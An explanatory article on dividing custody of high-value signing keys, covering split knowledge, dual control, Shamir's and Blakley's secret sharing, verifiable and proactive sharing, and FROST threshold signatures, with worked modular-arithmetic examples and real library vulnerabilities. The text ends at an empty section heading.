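# Threshold secret sharing and key ceremonies for high-value signing keys

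## What a signing root is and why its custody is divided

A signing root is a private cryptographic key whose signatures devices accept without certification from a higher key. Software updates, website certificates and the domain name system (which translates names such as example.org into network addresses) all depend on such keys. Anyone who can use a signing root can make false data pass as genuine wherever people trust that key, and if its owner loses it, no higher authority can issue a replacement. Organisations that hold signing roots therefore often divide control among several people. They split the secret or the means of using it, keep the key in tamper-resistant hardware, and use it only in scripted sessions in front of witnesses. Armed forces divide nuclear codes and launch authority for related reasons, and some people now propose controlling AI chips and AI agents with keys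 that several parties hold.

### Keys and signatures

In public-key cryptography, keys come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and can hand the public key to anyone, because working out the private key from the public one would take an infeasible amount of computation.

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) describes signing a message in two steps. The signer first runs the message through a hash function, which reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone changes the data. The signer then transforms the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. The receiver computes the fingerprint afresh and uses the public key to check it against the signature. In RSA, one of the older schemes, the receiver can use the public key to recover the signer's fingerprint and then simply compare the two values. The check fails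 if somebody altered the message on the way or made the signature with a different private key.

A valid signature is good evidence that someone used a particular private key on exactly this data, but not that they had any right to use the key or that the decision behind the signature was sensible. An engineer who signs a faulty update produces a valid signature, and so does a thief with a copy of the key. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of the key-handling guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar point about the law. A digital signature can indicate commitment as a handwritten one does, but a court needs more than the cryptography to decide whether a named person is bound by it.

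### From a signature up to a root

The receiver still has to know whose public key it is. The usual solution is a certificate, a small file that contains the public key and names its owner. A certification authority (CA), an organisation that vouches for the owner's identity, signs the certificate. The receiver checks the CA's signature with the CA's public key, then uses the public key in the certificate to check the signature on the data.

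This only moves the question to the CA's own key. A second authority can certify that key, and a third can certify the second's, but the chain has to end somewhere, and the key at the end is the signing root. A root often comes with a self-signed certificate, meaning that the public key in the certificate also verifies the signature on it. Anyone can make such a certificate. Barker and Barker note that the signature protects the contents from alteration but does not guarantee that they are authentic, and that trust in the certificate comes from the procedures for distributing it.

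So the public half of the root has to reach the checking device by some other route, usually before the device needs it. That pre-installed public key is the trust anchor. (NIST's glossary applies the term to the authority or its certificate, but the device uses the public key to do the checking.) IANA manages the top of the domain name system, and its *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists the root keys whose public halves the lookup servers must have configured.

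### What follows from theft, and from loss

A hypothetical manufacturer sells a million electricity meters, each with the same public key built in. A meter installs an update only if the update's signature verifies under that key.

A thief who copies the private key can sign an update that does anything the hardware allows, and every meter will accept it. The owner of an ordinary key could ask the authority above it to revoke the key, but a root key has no authority above it. The manufacturer could try to send out a new public key in an update signed with the old private key, but the thief can do the same, and whoever reaches a meter first controls it. Barker and Barker write that after a root CA's key is compromised, everyone who uses the system has to obtain and install a new trust anchor, typically by expensive physical procedures, and that for this reason "elaborate precautions to avoid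 compromise may be justified."

A leaked key also casts doubt on every signature ever made with it, unless something other than the signature shows that the data existed before the leak. In Barker and Barker's example, someone receives a signed message on day 1 and later learns that the signing key was compromised on day 15. The receiver can still have confidence in the message because they had it before day 15, but that confidence now depends on their safekeeping of the message rather than on the signature alone. Barker and Barker consider an undetected compromise the worst kind. If a root key is stolen, recovery can't begin until someone notices the theft.

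Suppose instead that the only copy of the private key burns in a fire. No attacker gains anything, and the meters keep running their current software, but the manufacturer can no longer sign updates for them. Security holes found later stay open, and the manufacturer cannot send a replacement public key, because the meters would accept it only if it were signed with the lost key. A technician has to visit each meter, just as after a theft. A loss differs from a theft mainly in that it does harm more slowly and the owner discovers it at the next attempt to sign.

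Replacing a root is slow even when nothing has gone wrong. IANA generated the successor to the current domain name root key in April 2024 and scheduled it to start signing in October 2026, leaving a long standby period for the new public key to spread.

### Why copies do not settle the matter

A spare copy of a signing key protects against loss, but it is also one more thing to steal. Adi Shamir described this problem in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which introduced one of the first practical solutions. According to Shamir, the most secure arrangement is a single well-guarded copy, but a breakdown, sudden death or act of sabotage can then make the key permanently inaccessible. Keeping several copies in different places removes that danger but creates more opportunities for intrusion, betrayal and error. Encrypting the copies doesn't help much, since the encryption key then needs guarding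 too.

The official guidance reflects the same tension. Barker and Barker advise that backing up a private signing key is not usually desirable, because a second copy casts doubt on who made a given signature. They allow exceptions, such as a CA's signing key, where the owner could not replace the key and distribute a new public key in good time. So some of the keys that would do the most harm if stolen also have the strongest case for a backup. As an alternative, they suggest generating a second key pair in advance and distributing its public key, in case the first private key becomes unavailable. This avoids copying a key, but devices will then trust signatures from two private keys instead of one.

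To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that over some period anything kept in a safe has a 1% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen, and that what happens to one safe doesn't affect the others.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One copy in one safe | 1% | 1% |
| Three full copies in three safes | 0.0001% | about 3% |
| Three pieces, all of them needed | about 3% | 0.0001% |
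| Three pieces, any two sufficient | about 0.03% | about 0.03% |

Copying the key reduces the risk of loss but increases the risk of theft, and cutting it into pieces that must all be present does the reverse. Only the last arrangement reduces both risks compared with a single copy. This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the safes are compromised independently, which can fail because one fire can reach two safes in the same building and one dishonest locksmith can reach all three.

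### Split knowledge, dual control and thresholds

Split knowledge means that no one person knows the whole secret. For example, one employee might know the first three digits of a safe's six-digit combination, and a colleague the last three. Neither knows enough to open the safe directly, but each would need to try at most a thousand combinations, compared with a million for a stranger.

Whether this counts as *split knowledge* depends on the definition. NIST's online glossary lists several from government documents. The loosest requires only that no individual or team know all of the data, and the safe meets it. Under the strictest, if rebuilding a key takes k shares (a share is one holder's piece of a split secret), any k − 1 of them must give no information about the key, except possibly its length, and the safe falls far short of this.

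In *PCI Requirement 3.6.6*, Bartels (2017) admits that many payment-card security assessors, Bartels included, misunderstood the rule on split knowledge for years. Giving two people half of an encryption key each may be dual control, but in Bartels's view it is not split knowledge, because the holder of half of a 128-bit key has only 2<sup>64</sup> possibilities left to try instead of 2<sup>128</sup>. Bartels recommends that each custodian bring a full 128-bit string. A program then combines the two strings bit by bit, writing a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they agree. If the strings are random, one of them alone is useless, because for every possible key there is exactly one string the other custodian might be holding.

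Dual control means that an action needs two or more people, whatever each of them knows. Shirey defines it as a procedure in which two or more entities, usually persons, act together to protect a resource so that none of them can access it alone. A simple example is a door with two locks, where two people each hold one of the keys. Both people may know what is behind the door.

A system can have dual control without split knowledge. For the keys that encrypt other keys in storage, Barker and Barker suggest, as one option, a safe with dual access control. If such a key is printed whole on a sheet of paper, it takes two people to open the safe, but either of them can then read the key, and one who photographs it no longer needs the other. This is presumably why NIST's *two-person control* definition requires continuous surveillance of the material by at least two authorised people, each able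 to detect an incorrect procedure. NIST's *dual authorization* entry sets the same condition of competence, without which a second person adds little protection.

Knowledge of a key can also be divided when control over its use is not. Two custodians might enter their strings into a signing device on the day it is installed, after which any single operator can sign with the key, though nobody knows it. Written policies do not always distinguish divided knowledge from dual control. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Glossary*, the reference for the payment-card industry, includes divided knowledge of the key in its definition of dual control for manual key handling, so a claim that an organisation has "dual control" can mean different things.

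In an m-of-n threshold, any m of n holders can act together and any fewer cannot. A group large enough to meet the threshold is a quorum. Suppose a company has seven officers and any three of them can authorise a signature. The company can still sign if four are unavailable. Two dishonest officers cannot sign anything on their own, but three can sign whatever they like. Blocking a signature takes n − m + 1 holders, so five of the seven officers would have to refuse. The two-lock door is a 2-of-2 threshold, so losing either key keeps everybody out.

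Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. If every executive has a copy of the key, signing is convenient, but any one of them can commit fraud. Requiring every executive to take part is safe but inconvenient. With a threshold of three, a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. Shamir's scheme applies such a threshold to knowledge, so that any m shares restore the secret and any fewer leave every possible value equally likely. With five shares and a threshold of three, the owner can still recover the key after two shares are destroyed and a thief copies two of the remaining three, and the thief learns nothing about the key. A threshold can also govern participation, as when a machine signs only after three officers have inserted their cards.

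### Hardware and ceremony

A hardware security module, or HSM, is a tamper-resistant device that holds private keys and signs with them without releasing them unencrypted. Barker and Barker describe cases that resist tampering and show signs of it, and sensors that detect changes in voltage or temperature that might indicate tampering. The device erases its sensitive data if someone tries to break in. Since no human needs to see the key, the owner has to divide control over the device. A root key kept in an HSM still needs a backup elsewhere, because an attempted theft can cause the device to erase the key.

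A key ceremony is a scripted, recorded and witnessed session in which people generate, use or destroy a high-value key. Its purpose is to provide evidence of who was present, what they did and whether they followed the script, which a signature cannot provide. For example, IANA publishes with each root key a signed attestation and a link to the ceremony that produced the key.

Four questions bring out most of what matters in any such arrangement.

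1. Who can misuse the key? With seven officers and a threshold of three, any three of them can, and perhaps also a technician who can tamper with the machine that counts their cards.
2. Who can block its use? Five officers can, but so can one landlord if the only signing device is in a building that the landlord can lock.
3. How does the owner repair a loss? Replacing one missing share is a small job if enough of the others survive. Replacing the root means reaching every device that holds the trust anchor.
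4. How would outsiders know? A signature from an honest quorum and a signature from a thief verify in the same way, so outsiders have to rely on some other record, and on whoever keeps it.

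## Splitting a secret so that any m of n shares restore it

In the simplest secure split, the holders need every share to restore the key. *On Secret Sharing Systems* (Karnin, Greene and Hellman, 1983) describes this split for any number of holders. The owner gives each holder except the last a random string as long as the key. To make the last string, the owner combines the key with all the random strings by XOR, the bit-by-bit operation that Bartels recommends for two custodians. If the key is 1011 and the first two holders have 0110 and 1100, the third gets 0001, and combining the three strings by XOR restores 1011.

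As with two custodians, holders who lack even one string know nothing about the key. Cutting a key into fragments, by contrast, gets weaker as the number of holders grows, because a group missing one fragment has less left to guess. If four people each hold 32 bits of a 128-bit key, three of them together have only about 4.3 billion keys left to try, which a desktop computer can easily do. The owner could use the same search to replace a lost fragment, but three holders could also use it to steal the key.

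The XOR split has the opposite weakness, because losing any one string means losing the key. Karnin and colleagues call this the "silverfish threat", after an insect that eats the punch cards people stored keys on at the time.

A threshold can be built from all-or-nothing splits, but the result is unwieldy. Shamir starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet and any five cannot. Each group of five requires a lock that none of its members can open but every other scientist can. There are 462 ways to pick five people out of eleven, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist has to carry 252 keys. The same plan works for a digital key if the owner splits it by XOR into 462 strings and gives each scientist 252 of them. With 21 scientists and the same majority rule, the number of strings rises to 352,716.

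### Shamir's scheme

Shamir's solution gives each holder a single number, however many holders there are. It works because two points determine a straight line, three points determine a parabola, and in general m points determine a curve of the form a<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>1</sub>x + … + a<sub>m−1</sub>x<sup>m−1</sup>. The secret is the height of the curve at x = 0, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any m of these points determine the whole curve, including the secret.

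With ordinary whole numbers, the points would reveal information about the secret. For example, the curve f(x) = 13 + 5x + 9x² hides the secret 13 and has a height of 59 at x = 2. The terms in x and x² are always even when x = 2, so the holder of that point can tell that the secret is odd. Shamir therefore works modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. This removes such patterns, and because p is prime, we can still divide by anything except zero.

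The procedure for an m-of-n threshold has four steps.

1. The dealer, meaning the person or machine that splits the secret, chooses a prime p larger than both the secret and the number of holders.
2. The dealer picks m − 1 coefficients at random, each equally likely to be any number from 0 to p − 1, and uses the secret s as the constant term: f(x) = s + a<sub>1</sub>x + … + a<sub>m−1</sub>x<sup>m−1</sup>.
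3. The dealer privately sends each holder i the point (i, f(i)) with f(i) taken modulo p. Nobody gets the point at zero.
4. To restore the secret, any m holders pool their points and work out f(0).

They don't need to find the whole curve in the last step. A formula known as Lagrange interpolation gives the height at zero directly. If the m holders have the points (x<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>) to (x<sub>m</sub>, y<sub>m</sub>), then

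s = λ<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub> + … + λ<sub>m</sub>y<sub>m</sub> (mod p),

where the weight λ<sub>i</sub> is the product, over every other holder j in the group, of x<sub>j</sub> / (x<sub>j</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>).

A 3-of-5 example uses p = 31 and the same curve, f(x) = 13 + 5x + 9x². At x = 2 the height is 59, and subtracting 31 leaves 28. The five shares are (1, 27), (2, 28), (3, 16), (4, 22) and (5, 15).

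Suppose that holders 1, 3 and 5 meet. Holder 1's weight is (3 × 5) / ((3 − 1)(5 − 1)), or 15/8. Modulo 31, dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 8 × 4 = 32, which leaves 1. So the weight is 60, which leaves 29. The other two come out the same way:

| Holder | Share | Weight as a fraction | Weight modulo 31 | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 15/8 | 29 | 783 |
| 3 | 16 | −5/4 | 22 | 352 |
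| 5 | 15 | 3/8 | 12 | 180 |

The products add up to 1,315, which is 42 × 31 + 13, so the holders recover the secret, 13. The weights depend only on which holders are present. Holders 1, 2 and 3 would use the weights 3, 28 and 1 instead, and would also get 13.

In Shamir's example of a company that signs cheques, each executive carries a point on a magnetic card and the signing machine does this arithmetic. The company can give a new executive a point without changing anyone else's card. It can also give some people more points than others. Shamir suggests three for the president, two for each vice-president and one for every other executive. With a threshold of three, the president can sign alone, and a vice-president needs one colleague.

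### Blakley's planes

George Blakley independently found a different solution and published it in 1979, a few months before Shamir published his. In TU Berlin's *Blakley's Scheme and Alternative Constructions*, the secret is the first coordinate of a point in m-dimensional space, and the other coordinates are random. For a threshold of three, each holder gets the equation of a plane through that point. Two planes meet in a line, which leaves the point undetermined, and a third plane cuts the line at the point. The dealer must choose the planes so that any three meet only at that point. Karnin and colleagues describe Blakley's original version as probabilistic because the intersection was very likely, but not guaranteed, to be a unique point.

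The two schemes are closely related. Holder 1's share in the example amounts to the equation a<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub> = 27, and holder 2's to a<sub>0</sub> + 2a<sub>1</sub> + 4a<sub>2</sub> = 28. Each equation describes a plane through the point (13, 5, 9), whose first coordinate is the secret. In Shamir's scheme the holder's number determines the tilt of the plane, so the holder needs to keep only the right-hand side of the equation. A general plane takes several numbers to describe, which is presumably why Shamir called Blakley's scheme "somewhat less efficient".

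### Why two shares reveal nothing

Suppose a thief steals shares 1 and 3. The line where their planes meet has 31 points on it, one for every possible secret. Some of the curves that fit both stolen shares are these:

| Secret | Curve through (1, 27) and (3, 16) | Share 5 would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12x + 15x² | 1 |
| 1 | 1 + 21x + 5x² | 14 |
| 13 | 13 + 5x + 9x² | 15 |
| 17 | 17 + 10x | 5 |
| 20 | 20 + 6x + x² | 13 |

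The thief could list all 31 curves and would still have no reason to prefer one to another.

For any threshold m, any m − 1 shares and the point (0, s) for a candidate secret s make m points. Lagrange's formula gives a polynomial of degree at most m − 1 through these points. There is only one such polynomial. If there were two, their difference would be a polynomial of degree at most m − 1 with m zeros, and modulo a prime only the zero polynomial satisfies this. So each candidate secret corresponds to exactly one choice of the random coefficients.

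The dealer chose the m − 1 random coefficients from p<sup>m−1</sup> equally likely combinations. Whatever the secret is, exactly one of those combinations produces the stolen shares, so the chance of seeing them is 1/p<sup>m−1</sup> for every secret. Because that chance is always the same, seeing the shares shouldn't change the thief's beliefs about the secret. LibreTexts' *Shamir Secret Sharing* extends the counting to smaller groups of holders, whose shares look like independent random numbers. The argument doesn't depend on any limit to the thief's computing power, so unlike the security of a signature, it will still hold if someone builds a much faster computer.

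A similar argument shows that the shares can't be smaller. If a share had fewer possible values than the secret, m − 1 colluding holders could try every value of the missing share, rebuild the secret from each, and rule out every secret that never appeared. Karnin and colleagues proved that in any scheme with this kind of secrecy, each share must be at least as long as a uniformly random secret, and Shamir's shares are exactly that long.

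### Two mistakes in real software

The proof needs every coefficient to be uniformly random, including the possibility of zero. The library written by Privy, which makes cryptocurrency wallet software, splits a secret one byte at a time in a number system with 256 elements, so the highest coefficient is zero about once in 256 times. Heiderich and Conde (2023), in *Audit-Report Privy.io Shamir Secret Sharing 02.2023*, rated this a high-severity fault, arguing that the curve then has a lower degree and that one holder fewer than the threshold can recover the byte. Privy changed the code to rule out zero, so the highest coefficient no longer meets the proof's requirement.

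The table shows why this was a mistake. Holders 1 and 3 can draw a straight line through their points, and it reaches 17 at x = 0. If the dealer allows a zero coefficient for x², 17 is as likely as any other secret. If the software forbids a zero coefficient, the two holders know that the secret isn't 17. Each time the dealer splits the same secret again, they can rule out another number.

Eliminating the 255 wrong values for one byte would take about 1,560 splits on average. *Allowing zero leading coefficients in our open-source SSS library* (MacPherson, 2025) reports that an attacker would have needed thousands of splits of the same key, and that this had not happened. Shamir's paper describes the scheme in a page, but an experienced auditing firm still recommended the wrong fix, which took almost two years to undo. Other reviewers raised the problem in 2023, the firm reversed its advice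 in April 2024, and Privy removed the ban on zero leading coefficients in January 2025.

The second, more dangerous mistake is to give a holder the point at zero, which is the secret itself. Some programs let participants use their own identification numbers as x-coordinates and reject the number zero. Trail of Bits' *Disclosing Shamir’s Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021) lists six code libraries that checked the number as written but not its remainder. In the example, a participant numbered 31 would pass the check and receive f(31), which equals f(0) modulo 31. Five of the six maintainers had fixed the fault by the time of the disclosure.

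### A dealer who makes mistakes, or cheats

A dealer may issue a wrong share, through malice or a typing error. Suppose holder 2 gets 27 instead of 28. Holders 1, 3 and 5 still recover the secret, 13, but holders 1, 2 and 3 get 16. The bad share looks normal, so if the shares are a backup, the owner may not discover the error until years later, when the original key is gone. Feldman (1987) pointed out in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* that authenticating the shares doesn't solve this, since a faulty dealer can authenticate bad ones.

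In Feldman's remedy, the dealer takes a fixed number g and publishes g raised to the power of each coefficient, modulo a second, larger prime. These powers are easy to compute, but for suitably large numbers nobody knows a practical way to recover the exponents on an ordinary computer, so the coefficients stay hidden. This is known as the discrete logarithm problem. Multiplying two powers of g adds their exponents, so holder i can combine the published values into what g<sup>f(i)</sup> should be and compare the result with g raised to the power of their own share.

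For the running example, 311 can serve as the second prime and 15 as g, because the powers of 15 modulo 311 repeat after exactly 31 steps. The coefficients 13, 5 and 9 become 146, 224 and 7. Holder 2 computes 15<sup>28</sup>, which leaves 169, and then 146 × 224² × 7⁴, which also leaves 169. The exponents 2 and 4 are the values of x and x² at x = 2. The false share would have given 15<sup>27</sup>, which leaves 32, and holder 2 would have known at once that something was wrong. (With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying 31 exponents.)

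One of the published values, g<sup>s</sup>, is a disguised copy of the secret. This does no harm in signature schemes based on discrete logarithms, where g<sup>s</sup> is the public key anyway, and it lets the holders confirm that they have shares of the right key. For other secrets, g<sup>s</sup> can reveal information. *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) avoids this by mixing a second random number into each published value. Every possible secret then fits the published values equally well, but each share is twice as long.

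Pedersen's version keeps the secret unconditionally hidden, but a dealer who can solve the discrete logarithm problem can deal inconsistent shares without being caught. That is impossible in Feldman's scheme, though there the same ability would expose the secret. Pedersen showed that no scheme can avoid both weaknesses if only the dealer sends messages. Suppose even a dealer with unlimited computing power could not get inconsistent shares past the check. Then any value that passed the check for one more holder would lead to the same secret, so m − 1 holders could try values until one passed and combine it with their own shares. They might need an enormous amount of computing, but the secrecy would no longer be unconditional.

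Even a dealer who follows the rules knows the whole secret. Pedersen describes a way to do without a dealer. Each holder picks a random number and uses the verifiable scheme to deal shares of it to all the others. Everyone then adds up the shares they have received. Adding several curves gives another curve of the same kind, so the totals are shares of the sum of all the random numbers, which nobody knows. The sum is random if at least one honest holder chooses at random, provided that fewer than m of the others collude.

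In this method, if one participant uses a curve of higher degree than agreed, the sum also has the higher degree, and the usual quorum can no longer use the key. The threshold might even exceed the number of holders. Each participant publishes one value per coefficient, so the others could detect this by counting the values, but Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) reports that ten implementations did not.

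### A holder who submits a false share

When the holders meet to restore the secret, one of them can lie about their share. *How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* (Tompa and Woll, 1988) showed how much a single liar can gain. In the example, suppose holder 1 has the share 27 but announces 12. The sum becomes 29 × 12 + 22 × 16 + 12 × 15 = 880, which is 12 modulo 31, so holders 3 and 5 believe that the secret is 12. Holder 1 knows that this result is one too low. To plan the lie, holder 1 needed to know only who would attend, because the weights depend on nothing else.

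If the secret is a signing key, a false share will restore a wrong key, whose signatures fail under the public key. For other secrets, Heiderich and Conde suggest keeping a hash of the secret to compare with the result. Neither method identifies the liar, but spare shares can help. In a 3-of-5 scheme with all five shares present and one of them false, only one curve passes through four of the points, and the fifth belongs to the liar. Feldman's published values identify the liar without spare shares, because the others can check each share as its holder announces it.

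Tompa and Woll wanted protection that didn't depend on the difficulty of any mathematical problem. In their scheme, the dealer gives each holder a secret, random x-coordinate instead of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses a prime much larger than the range of permitted secrets. To pass off a false secret, the cheaters need a false curve that goes through the honest holder's point. A false curve can cross the true one in at most m − 1 places, and the cheaters don't know where the honest holder's point lies, so the reconstructed value almost always falls outside the permitted range. For a 128-bit secret and a threshold of three, a prime of about 169 bits keeps the cheaters' chance of success below one in a trillion.

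Even then, the cheaters learn the real secret while the honest holder learns only that someone cheated. To prevent this, Tompa and Woll hide the secret at a random position in a list where every other entry is an agreed dummy value. The holders restore the entries one at a time and stop at the first that is not the dummy. A cheater who lies too early is very likely to be exposed before the secret appears, so cheaters have to guess the position, which works about 1% of the time with a list of a hundred entries. For a signing key it may be simpler to have holders enter their shares into a device that displays neither the shares nor the result.

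### Shares stolen one at a time

A threshold of three protects against a thief who can reach only two shares, but a root key may stay in use for many years, and a thief can collect shares one at a time over that period. Shamir had already noted that the dealer could issue new shares of the same secret by picking a new curve with the same constant term. In 1995 Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues showed in *Proactive Secret Sharing* how the holders can do this themselves, without a dealer and without restoring the secret.

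The holders add a random curve whose height at zero is 0. In the example this might be 7x + 2x², which adds 9, 22, 8, 29 and 23 to the five shares. The new shares are 5, 19, 24, 20 and 7. Holders 1, 3 and 5 now compute 29 × 5 + 22 × 24 + 12 × 7 = 757, which again leaves 13. A thief who took shares 1 and 3 before the change and share 5 after it gets 10, and can't correct the error without knowing the added curve. Every holder contributes a random curve of this kind and sends each of the others its value at the recipient's position, so that no single person knows the combined curve.

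Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that lasts five years. With a weekly refresh, an attacker has one week instead of five years to steal enough shares. The full protocol also lets the holders detect damaged shares and replace them without revealing them to anyone else. It assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the holders in any one period. An attacker inside a holder's computer during a refresh counts as present in the periods before and after it.

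Refreshing shares protects the secret only if the holders erase their old shares. Three old shares still give 13, because the secret has not changed. When a holder leaves, the others can refresh their shares so that the former holder's share no longer combines with theirs. However, a full quorum of former holders who kept their old shares could still restore the key. Only a new key fully removes this risk, and replacing a signing root means updating every device that holds the trust anchor.

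### The moment of rebuilding

In Shamir's example, the company's signing machine reads three cards, builds a temporary copy of the key, signs the cheque and destroys the copy. Shamir remarks that the machine contains no secret information and so needs no protection against inspection. This is true only while the machine is idle. During signing, the whole key is in its memory, and anyone who has altered the machine beforehand can keep a copy. The thief can then sign alone, despite the threshold and any later refresh of the shares.

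This risk depends on what the shares are for. An owner who keeps them only as a backup may never need to combine them, but a company that signs fifty cheques a day with the key would rebuild it fifty times a day. One precaution is to combine the shares only inside a hardware security module. Another is to use a threshold signature scheme, in which the holders produce a signature from their shares without assembling the key.

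## Signing jointly without assembling the key

A company that signs cheques can avoid rebuilding its key in two ways. Under a multisignature rule, each officer has an ordinary key pair, and whoever verifies the cheque counts the valid signatures. With a threshold signature, the officers hold shares of one key and use them to compute a single signature.

### Counting separate signatures

A multisignature rule needs no new cryptography. The checking device stores n public keys and a number m, and accepts data once it has valid signatures from m of those keys. It has to count keys rather than signatures, or one holder could sign twice and be counted twice.

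In *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a rule for robot software under which several parties, for example a manufacturer, a customer and a regulator, must all approve a package before a robot installs it. The signature file grew from 457 bytes with one signer to 1,200 with three, and checking took 2.46 times as long. In 15,000 simulated attacks, the software did equally well whether it required one, two or three signatures. However, the attackers were mostly outsiders or publishers whose keys the operator had already removed. None of the trials tested a stolen key that the operator still accepted, and protection against such a key is the main reason to require several signatures. The published formula also counts valid signatures without stating that they must come from different keys.

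Qin and colleagues decided that their users didn't yet need a threshold signature, because it would require all the signers to take part in one interactive computation. Under their rule, the manufacturer can sign on Monday and the regulator on Friday, each using its own equipment.

### One signature from several shares

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies FROST, the best-documented threshold signature scheme. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, a family that includes the widely used Ed25519.

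An ordinary Schnorr signer has a private key s and a public key Y = g<sup>s</sup>, where g is a fixed number of the kind Feldman used. To sign, they pick a random number r, called a nonce because they must use it only once, and compute R = g<sup>r</sup>. They hash R, Y and the message together to get a number c, the challenge, and compute the response z = r + cs. The signature is the pair (R, z). The verifier recomputes c and checks that g<sup>z</sup> = R × Y<sup>c</sup>.

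The response contains s only once, multiplied by the public number c. Lagrange interpolation recovers s as a weighted sum of shares, so each holder can multiply their weighted share by c and hide the result with their own nonce. Someone else can then add these hidden results together.

The holders first need shares of a key. Connolly and colleagues leave the method open and describe only a trusted dealer. The holders can avoid needing a dealer by using Pedersen's method, a form of distributed key generation. In the running example, suppose the five holders pick the random numbers 3, 10, 7, 25 and 30. The private key is their sum modulo 31, which is 13, but nobody needs to compute it. Each holder publishes 15 raised to their own number, modulo 311, which gives 265, 105, 18, 260 and 83. The product of these values modulo 311 is 146, the public key. The holders should also prove that they know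 the numbers behind their published values, so that the last to publish can't choose a value that cancels out the others.

Signing takes two rounds. A coordinator passes messages between the holders but holds no secrets itself. *FROST* (Crites, Gouvea and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations in compact form.

1. In round one, each participating holder i picks two random nonces, d<sub>i</sub> and e<sub>i</sub>, and sends the coordinator the commitments D<sub>i</sub> = g<sup>d<sub>i</sub></sup> and E<sub>i</sub> = g<sup>e<sub>i</sub></sup>.
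2. In round two, the coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments. For each participant, the holders hash that participant's number, the public key, the message and the list to get a binding factor ρ<sub>i</sub>.
3. Each holder multiplies together the values D<sub>i</sub> × E<sub>i</sub><sup>ρ<sub>i</sub></sup> for all participants to get R, and hashes R, Y and the message to get the challenge c.
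4. Holder i, whose share is s<sub>i</sub> and whose Lagrange weight is λ<sub>i</sub>, returns z<sub>i</sub> = d<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>i</sub>ρ<sub>i</sub> + cλ<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub> and deletes both nonces.
5. The coordinator adds up the responses to get z and publishes (R, z).

Suppose holders 1, 3 and 5 sign, and the hash function gives the binding factors in the table and a challenge of 4. Nonces, weights and responses are modulo 31, and commitments are modulo 311.

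| Holder | Nonces d, e | Commitments D, E | Binding factor ρ | d + eρ | Weight × share | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 9 | 243, 7 | 5 | 18 | 8 | 19 |
| 3 | 11, 2 | 20, 225 | 8 | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| 5 | 20, 6 | 140, 250 | 3 | 7 | 25 | 14 |

The commitments combine to R = 234, and the responses add up to 42, which is 11 modulo 31. The verifier computes 15<sup>11</sup> and 234 × 146<sup>4</sup>, and both equal 20 modulo 311. The signature is valid because the nonce terms add up to r, the exponent of R, and the weighted shares add up to s, the private key, so z = r + cs as usual, even though no participant has computed s.

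### Fresh nonces and the binding factor

If an ordinary Schnorr signer uses a nonce twice, anyone can work out the private key. Suppose the nonce is 21, the key s is 13, and arithmetic is modulo 31. A challenge of 4 gives the response 21 + 4s = 11, and a challenge of 10 gives 21 + 10s = 27. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves 6s = 16, so s is 13. In FROST each response contains two nonces, but three responses made with the same pair are generally enough to solve for the holder's share.

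A lone Ed25519 signer avoids accidentally reusing a nonce by deriving it from the key and the message. This is unsafe in a group because a dishonest participant can ask for a second signature on the same message and change only their own commitment. The honest holder would then use the same nonces with a new challenge. Connolly and colleagues therefore require fresh randomness every time, hashed together with the holder's share in case the random number generator is poor. Restoring a signing computer from a backup could also cause nonce reuse if the backup contains unused nonces.

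The binding factor prevents a subtler forgery. Suppose each holder used only one nonce, and m − 1 dishonest holders opened many signing sessions at once with the same honest holder. They wait for the honest holder's commitment in each session before choosing their own. Then they multiply the honest holder's commitments together, use the product as part of the commitment for a message the honest holder has never seen, and compute that message's challenge. By varying their own commitments, they search for challenges in the open sessions that add up to that challenge. If they find them, the honest holder's responses add up to the response they need to complete the forgery. The search becomes practical when enough sessions are open.

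In FROST, changing any commitment or message changes the binding factors, and therefore the honest holder's effective nonce for that session. This in turn changes the forged message's challenge, which is the value the attackers are trying to match.

### What dishonest participants can still do

According to Crites and colleagues, an attacker who controls the coordinator and m − 1 holders can't forge a signature. The original proof assumed that the attacker chooses which holders to corrupt at the start. For a key used for years, it is more realistic to assume that the attacker picks holders as opportunities arise. A 2025 proof covers this case when the number of corrupted holders is at most half the threshold. Beyond that, it needs an additional assumption about a mathematical problem first described in the same work.

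Stopping a signature is much easier, because one wrong response spoils it and FROST cannot finish if a response is missing. The coordinator can identify which holder sent a wrong response by checking whether g<sup>z<sub>i</sub></sup> = D<sub>i</sub> × E<sub>i</sub><sup>ρ<sub>i</sub></sup> × Y<sub>i</sub><sup>cλ<sub>i</sub></sup>, where Y<sub>i</sub> = g<sup>s<sub>i</sub></sup> is a value that distributed key generation lets everyone compute. The coordinator can then start again with a different holder. The mathematics does not ensure that holders read what they sign, so Connolly and colleagues recommend that each holder check the message before responding.

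### Who signed, and how to replace them

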